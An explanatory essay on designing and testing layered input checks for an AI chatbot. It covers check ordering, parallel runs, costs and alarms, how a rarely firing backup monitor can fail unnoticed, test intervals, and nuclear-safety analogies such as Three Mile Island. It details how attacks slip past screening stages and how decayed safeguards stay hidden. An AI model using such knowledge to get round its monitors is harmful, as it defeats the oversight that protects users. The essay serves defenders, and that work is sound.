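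Majhi and colleagues measured how many attacks a pipeline can miss because of screening. Their pipeline, GuardChain, runs text patterns first, then the decision trees, then Mamba. The decision trees settle any request they score below 0.35 or above 0.65 and escalate the rest. On 3,196 attacks from sources missing from the training data, the decision trees cleared 2,307, or 72%, without escalating them to Mamba. Mamba caught 97.5% of these attacks when it received all of them.

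For this traffic, Majhi and colleagues estimate that the pipeline costs $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. Their estimate appears to include only the cost of the stage that decided each request. The 20% of requests that Mamba decided had also gone through the decision trees, and adding that cost brings the total to about $4.15. This reduces the saving from 47% to 39%. Most of the missed attacks in this set were missed by the decision trees, the cheaper stage.

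### When checks can safely trade places

For the reasons given earlier, the company shouldn't swap the order of two checks if either one rewrites text or clears requests, or if they share stored state or a time budget. It also shouldn't swap them if a block by one would affect the user or the staff differently from a block by the other.

The nuclear control-room simulator described earlier has checks that fail this test. Lee and colleagues keep its ten guardrails in a fixed order, whichever ones are switched on. Messages go through a check on their origin, then a classifier, then policy rules. A rule that stops agents from silencing certain alarms runs after the safety advisor, so it still applies if someone overrides the advisor's veto. Some guardrails also depend on others, and the simulator won't start if a required one is missing.

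Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a sensible order for a mixed stack. The simple text filters run before the guard model, which needs much more compute, and both run before the components that change how the main model responds. The detectors therefore all read the user's original prompt, and the company could reorder them freely.

A time budget can make the order matter even for checks that never change the text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that aims to finish at least 90% of calls to each guardrail model within 100 milliseconds. In tests, 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds. If a company instead gave the whole pipeline 100 milliseconds, a slow check at the front could leave the last one too little time. For AI agents that do authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking the action if a review times out. If the software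 lets it through instead, swapping the order of two checks could let through something the last check would have caught, but only when the system is busy.

### Running checks in parallel

Checks that meet these conditions can run at the same time. If three checks take 5, 20 and 100 milliseconds, a request that passes takes 125 milliseconds when they run one after another and about 100 when they run together. In the company's ordinary traffic, running them together raises the cost per request from 21.08 to 21.10, because almost every request would go through all three checks anyway. If the software waits for every verdict, the company also gets a complete row of the verdict matrix for each request.

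Running a screen such as M in parallel with G loses the saving that the screen was meant to provide, because the company then pays for G on every request.

NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running independent checks in parallel when they spend most of their time waiting for another service, such as a model on a different server. Checks that mainly use the local processor may gain nothing. NVIDIA also warns against running checks in parallel if any of them rewrites the input, because the result can then depend on which one finishes first. If the software cancels the remaining checks after the first block, the log attributes the block to whichever check blocked first.

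An input check can also run alongside the main model. OpenAI's software for building agents does this by default to reduce delay, but its documentation warns that the model may use tokens or run tools before the check blocks the request. The wasted tokens matter little if blocks are rare, but it is more serious if a tool has already deleted a file or sent an email. OpenAI therefore recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky.

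### Moving a check forward for its alerts

Reordering the checks barely changes the cost of ordinary traffic, so the company can choose the order for other reasons. In the earlier example, a block by M alerts the security team and adds a strike to the user's account, while K only refuses the request. Moving M from second place to first raises its alerts from 460 to 700 per million requests and adds 230 to a total cost of about 21 million.

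The company could also leave K first and still run M on the 300 requests that K blocks. This would cost 300 instead of 230, produce the same 700 alerts, and let K absorb a flood. During a flood, the company could stop running M on blocked requests, since a million more alerts about the same attack would be of little use to the security team.

The extra alerts from moving M ahead of K may include mistakes. If M flags harmless requests that K would have refused quietly, some innocent users may get strikes. If three strikes lead to a suspension, the company should count these cases before moving M.

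### What to measure again after a change

After a check moves, staff need to remeasure firing counts and conditional catch rates for it and for every check between its old and new positions. When check M moves ahead of the keyword filter K, M fires more often and K less often, even though the attacks are the same. An alarm for sudden changes would go off as if one kind of attack had surged and the keyword filter had failed. Recording the current order of checks with each log entry lets staff tell these shifts from real changes.

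If the checks met the conditions for swapping, reordering them should not change the total number of blocks on a fixed test set. A different total means the checks depend on each other in some way the company missed, or their verdicts vary from run to run. If any moved component rewrites text or clears traffic, the company has to retest the whole pipeline, including for false refusals.

Thresholds may also need adjusting when checks are moved. Liskowski and colleagues note that records that survive earlier filters tend to be harder to judge, with scores closer to the threshold. They allow for up to 50% more escalations than they would expect from the overall rate. Moving a veto check that blocks one request in a thousand will barely change the harmless traffic behind it, but moving a screen that clears 95% of requests changes nearly everything the next check receives.

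Finally, the company should measure delays and timeouts under heavy load, because an average from a quiet period can hide a check that times out when traffic is high.

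## Keeping a rarely firing check in working order

Suppose the company settles on the order K, G, M and keeps the monitor M as a backup, although M fires on only 2 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The company then has to make sure that M still works. A weekly end-to-end test, which sends the chatbot some harmful requests to see whether it answers them, is worth running but reveals almost nothing about M.

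### Why end-to-end tests miss a broken backup

Let each check's letter also stand for the set of requests it would block. Suppose that K and G together cover everything M would block:

M ⊆ K ∪ G

With M working, the pipeline blocks K ∪ G ∪ M, which is the same set as K ∪ G. If a dummy that passes everything replaces M, the pipeline still blocks K ∪ G, so every request gets the same final verdict. An end-to-end test therefore can't show whether M works, whatever requests the testers send.

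The same reasoning applies if M still blocks some of what it used to block, because faults that let requests through can stay hidden. It doesn't apply if M starts blocking new things. If a faulty update made M refuse recipes, users would complain the same day.

In the company's test set, M catches two requests that K and G both miss, but these help very little in testing whether M still works. If testers draw 100 of the 1,000 requests at random, the sample has only a 19% chance of including either of the two. If they send requests straight to M instead, five are enough to expose a complete failure, since a working M would miss all five only about once in 400 tries. A partial failure takes more requests. If M's solo catch rate has dropped from 70% to 50%, a direct test with 100 requests should produce about 50 blocks instead of 70, a much larger drop than chance would normally produce.

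### Defenses that decay out of sight

Engineers in other industries have had this problem for decades. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, calls it the fallacy of defense in depth in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*. He compares a plant technician with a driver in Paris at rush hour, who notices a mistake at once and corrects it. But if the technician disables a backup by mistake, the plant keeps running and nothing prompts a correction. The fault can then go unnoticed for months until a second one coincides with it.

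Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that when a breach of one defense has no visible effect, people trying to save time and money gradually wear the defenses down. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on which defenses other people have already weakened, and nobody knows about all of them. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different departments had added equipment, carried too many passengers and hurried the departures, and each decision made sense to the people who made it.

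The same could happen in an AI company. The team behind K might remove keywords that annoy customers, expecting M to catch those requests, while the team behind M raises its threshold, expecting K to catch what M misses. Each team's end-to-end test passes as long as G works.

Rasmussen draws on investigations of major accidents, which are bound to find decayed defenses. They don't reveal how many plants had equally decayed defenses but no accident, so they can't show how fast defenses usually decay. But the reason for the decay, that people can't respond to a fault they have no way of noticing, doesn't depend on those cases.

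Bakolas and Saleh (2011), in *Augmenting defense-in-depth with the concepts of observability and diagnosability from Control Theory*, point out that layers of defense can conceal how close a system is to an accident. In control theory, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs. A pipeline isn't observable in this sense if earlier filters catch or clear everything before it reaches a check, because the same inputs produce the same outputs whether the check works or is broken.

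Favarò and Saleh (2014), in *Observability-in-Depth*, conclude that operators must monitor such hidden faults directly. Under their principle, observability-in-depth, operators should be able to detect emerging hazards, know the condition of every safety barrier, and understand what accident could follow, so that their estimate of the danger stays close to the actual danger. If M breaks unnoticed, the company overestimates its backup by 460 catches per 1,000 harmful requests, but this doesn't affect users until G fails.

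### Three Mile Island

Favarò and Saleh's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Favarò and Saleh attribute this to a leak, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes it to a mechanical or electrical failure and doesn't mention a leak.

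The plant had backup pumps for this situation, but the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reports that both sets were "valved out of service" when the accident began. Favarò and Saleh write that the backup had been out of action since maintenance work two days earlier, apparently without the operators' knowledge. The control room had indicators for the valves, but tags covered them. The plant worked just as well without the backup while the main pumps were running.

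The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed afterward, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Other instruments suggested that the cooling system was getting too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. The operators took about two hours and 20 minutes to realize the reactor was losing coolant.

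The stuck valve seems to have mattered more than the disabled backup. The NRC's explanation of the accident doesn't mention the backup, and Favarò and Saleh cite an analysis by Andrew Hopkins, who concluded that the operators could have avoided the accident by leaving the emergency cooling on. The backup is still the closer match to M, because the plant's normal operation hid the backup's failure. Logs can mislead in the same way as the light, since an entry showing that the software sent a request to M doesn't prove that M evaluated it.

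Favarò and Saleh believe that better monitoring would have ended the accident before the core melted. But the sociologist Charles Perrow considered the accident "normal" for such a complex system, because the operators' information was too flawed for them to understand what was happening. Favarò and Saleh agree that the information was flawed but think designers can fix this. The operators needed a reliable reading of one valve. Adding alarms would not be enough, since the control room was already full of ringing alarms and flashing lights.

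### How often to test

A regular test limits how long a fault can stay hidden. Suppose M fails at an average rate of λ times a year, nothing except a test reveals the failure, and staff repair M immediately after a failed test. If they test M every T years and λT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so M stays broken for T/2 on average. The share of time that M is down is therefore about

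λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), because M can't fail again while it is broken. The table gives both results for one failure every two years, or λ = 0.5.

| Time between tests | Share of time down, by λT/2 | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the company never tests M, the chance that it is broken keeps growing and reaches 92% after five years.

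Rasmussen expects more benefit from reducing how long faults stay hidden than from making them rarer. In the formula, halving the test interval T has the same effect as halving the failure rate λ, but T is much easier to change. Moving from quarterly to weekly tests cuts the downtime to a thirteenth, whereas few engineers could make M fail a thirteenth as often.

Slow repairs add to the downtime. If staff take two weeks to fix M after a failed test, it is down for another 1.9% of the time, which nearly doubles the monthly figure. Incomplete tests are a bigger problem. Suppose the monthly test detects 90% of failures and only a yearly audit detects the rest. The failures caught monthly then cause 1.9% downtime and the others 2.5%, for a total of 4.4%. Even daily tests couldn't bring the total below 2.5%, so the company would gain more by improving the test than by running it more often.

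The company has to estimate the failure rate, λ, from its own records, and a record with no failures is weak evidence that λ is low. If two years of adequate testing find no failures, λ could still be as high as 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. The evidence is even weaker if the check hasn't been tested directly.

The formula also assumes that failures are spread evenly over time, but software often breaks when somebody changes it. Staff should therefore test M after every change to M or to the software around it. Scheduled tests are still necessary for changes that the company didn't make or didn't notice, such as an expired password or an update by a cloud provider.

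If G fails at a random moment, the chance that its backup, M, is down at that moment equals the share of time that M is down. This doesn't hold if one event breaks both checks. For example, a change in the format of users' messages could make both M and G read an empty text and pass it.

### What different tests can find

No single test finds every fault. The table gives four faults that could affect the company's pipeline.

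| Fault | A test that finds it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| M returns "safe" for everything | Harmful requests sent straight to M | End-to-end test |
| M flags requests, but the pipeline ignores the flags | End-to-end test in a copy without K and G | Harmful requests sent straight to M |
| A new voice feature never calls M | Direct check of the voice feature | Any test through the website |
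| G lets more harmful requests through | Alarm on M's firing rate | Harmful requests sent straight to M |

Like the audit, a direct test should include harmless requests and record M's scores. If the scores for the same harmful requests drift from 0.9 to 0.6 over several months while the threshold is 0.5, staff can find the cause before M starts missing them. Errors and timeouts should count as failed tests. The company should keep some test requests away from the people who train M, since a check that has memorized the test will pass even if it does badly on other requests.

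The test must also use the same version of M and settings as live traffic. Favarò and Saleh describe a similar flaw in tests of emergency cooling pumps at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Some water left through other pipes before it reached the flow meter, so a worn pump could go unnoticed. A direct test of M has this flaw if it calls a newly updated copy while users' requests still go to the old one.

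To learn whether M's verdict has any effect, staff can switch off K and G in an isolated copy of the system and send it the 1,000 harmful requests. The copy should block about 700. If it blocks none but M passes its direct test, the fault is in the connection between M and the rest of the pipeline. Switching off only G tests the situation the backup is meant for, and should produce 760 blocks. Testers have to send the requests slowly enough to stay under any rate limit, which could otherwise block them and make a broken M appear to work. A rate limit hid a flaw in this way in Maiorano's tests.

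### Alarms on firing rates

An alarm on M's firing rate can catch some of the faults that occur between direct tests. How quickly it does so depends on M's position. Suppose the company's 1,000 harmful requests arrive over a month among a million requests in all. Over a period in which staff expect ten firings, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000 if M is working, so having none almost certainly means a fault. In second place, behind K, M fires 460 times a month, so that period is 16 hours. It grows to five months if M is in last place, where it fires twice a month.

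Following up a random 5% of the requests that K and G block would shorten the wait. M would flag about 35 of them each month, so ten expected firings would take about eight days. False alarms also help. If M wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, it fires about 100 more times a month, and staff would notice within about three days if it stopped firing. But they would not notice a fault that stopped M from recognizing attacks and left its false alarms unchanged.

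Real harmful requests can be even rarer than in this example. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity. Even a check that ran first and caught every such request would need about 500,000 conversations to reach ten expected firings. This estimate is rough because 0.002% of the sample is only five conversations.

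Attacks also come in bursts. A quiet week may just mean that one persistent attacker has given up, so the company will get more false alarms than these calculations suggest.

As long as M works, a rise in its firing rate can also reveal that G has failed. If G starts passing everything, M's real catches jump from 2 to 460 a month.

Gnoni and Saleh's *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (2017) treats near-miss reports as one of three pillars of observability-in-depth, alongside inspection and continuous monitoring. A near miss is a sequence of events that stopped just short of an accident. Every correct block by the last check fits this description, because all the earlier checks have missed the request. With only two such blocks a month, staff can investigate each one and find out why K and G failed. Gnoni and Saleh stress that, besides collecting reports, somebody has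 to fix the causes and check that the fixes work.

### Testing every route to the model

Users can reach the same model through a website, a phone app, a voice feature or a developer interface, which lets other companies' software send requests directly. A check that works on one route may never run on another.

Suppose outside testers report that a company's chatbot answered many of their harmful requests. The company replies that some checks may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The testers then repeat the test on the website and get similar results.

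If the web results were comparable, inactive safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors. The safeguards may have been active on the website without preventing such mistakes, or they may not have worked there either. A log showing which safeguards ran on each answer could distinguish these possibilities, which error rates can't do.

Real chatbots can also behave differently on different routes. In early 2024, about 50 experts tested five AI models on common election questions through developer interfaces. The organizers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. A result on one route, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about another.

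Some differences between routes are deliberate. For example, a provider may leave certain checks to the developers who build on its model. It should keep a list of which checks are supposed to run on each route, so that testers can tell a deliberate omission from a mistake. Testing every combination of six routes and seven checks with five harmful requests each takes only 210 requests. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a route, because the team that builds a new feature may not know that M exists.

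### Whether to keep a dominated check

Testing M takes work, so the company should also ask whether M is worth keeping. The most important fact is M's catch rate on its own, which a direct test measures. If M catches almost nothing even when it receives every request, it has no value as a backup until somebody repairs it.

M catches 70%, so its value depends on how often G fails. If M always works and G is down 1% of the time (about seven hours a month), M adds about 2 catches a month in normal operation and an average of 4.6 during G's outages, or 6.6 in total. If the company tests M quarterly and M is down 6% of the time, the total falls to about 6.2.

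At the costs in the earlier example, running M on every request adds about 5% to the cost of the pipeline. If M wrongly blocks one harmless request in 10,000, it refuses about 100 harmless requests a month. That may be too many false refusals to justify stopping six or seven attempts to get phishing messages, but most people would accept them to stop the same number of attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon.

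The company can avoid most of the false refusals by running M in log-only mode except while G is down. On average, this keeps the 4.6 catches during outages and cuts the false refusals from 100 a month to 1. It gives up M's two unique catches and saves no compute. It also depends on noticing that G has failed. A crash is easy to detect, but if G silently passes everything, staff would have to notice that M's flags have jumped from about 3 a day to nearly 19, and M wouldn't block anything until they did.

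Another option is to move M up to second place, where it fires often enough for staff to notice a failure within a day. However, this does not reduce the false refusals.

Retraining M on requests that G misses would give it more unique catches but could make it a worse backup. Suppose, leaving K aside, that retraining raises M's catches among G's 40 misses from 4 to 20 but lowers its solo total from 700 to 400. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, the company would then catch 16 more while G works but 300 fewer while G is down. Retraining would therefore increase total catches only if G is down less than about 5% of the time. That threshold assumes harmful requests arrive at a steady rate, but an attacker who notices an outage might send far more than usual.

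Removing M makes sense if its false refusals outweigh its catches and the company can't run it in log-only mode. It also makes sense if M is likely to fail whenever G does, for example because both run on the same servers. A keyword list like K is much weaker, but it can keep working when every server that runs a language model is down. Before removing M permanently, the company could stop acting on its verdicts for a month and review what M would have blocked.

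### Retesting after an earlier check changes

A hidden fault in a later check can start to cause harm as soon as engineers relax an earlier one. Suppose customers complain about G, and engineers raise its threshold so that it passes another 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests. They expect M to catch 140 of these. If M broke last month, all 140 get through.

With quarterly tests, there is about a 6% chance that M is broken on the day of the change. Testing M just before the change removes nearly all of this risk. The engineers should test M on requests that the old G would have blocked but the new G will pass, because M's results on its earlier traffic may not apply to them. They can find these requests by running both versions of G on the same test set.

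Some of the newly passed requests will be harmless, which is why the engineers relaxed G. If M blocks many of them, the customers who complained will still get refusals, and the engineers may be tempted to loosen M as well. They would then have to repeat the test of K and M together without G, because they could no longer count on the backup to make the 760 catches.
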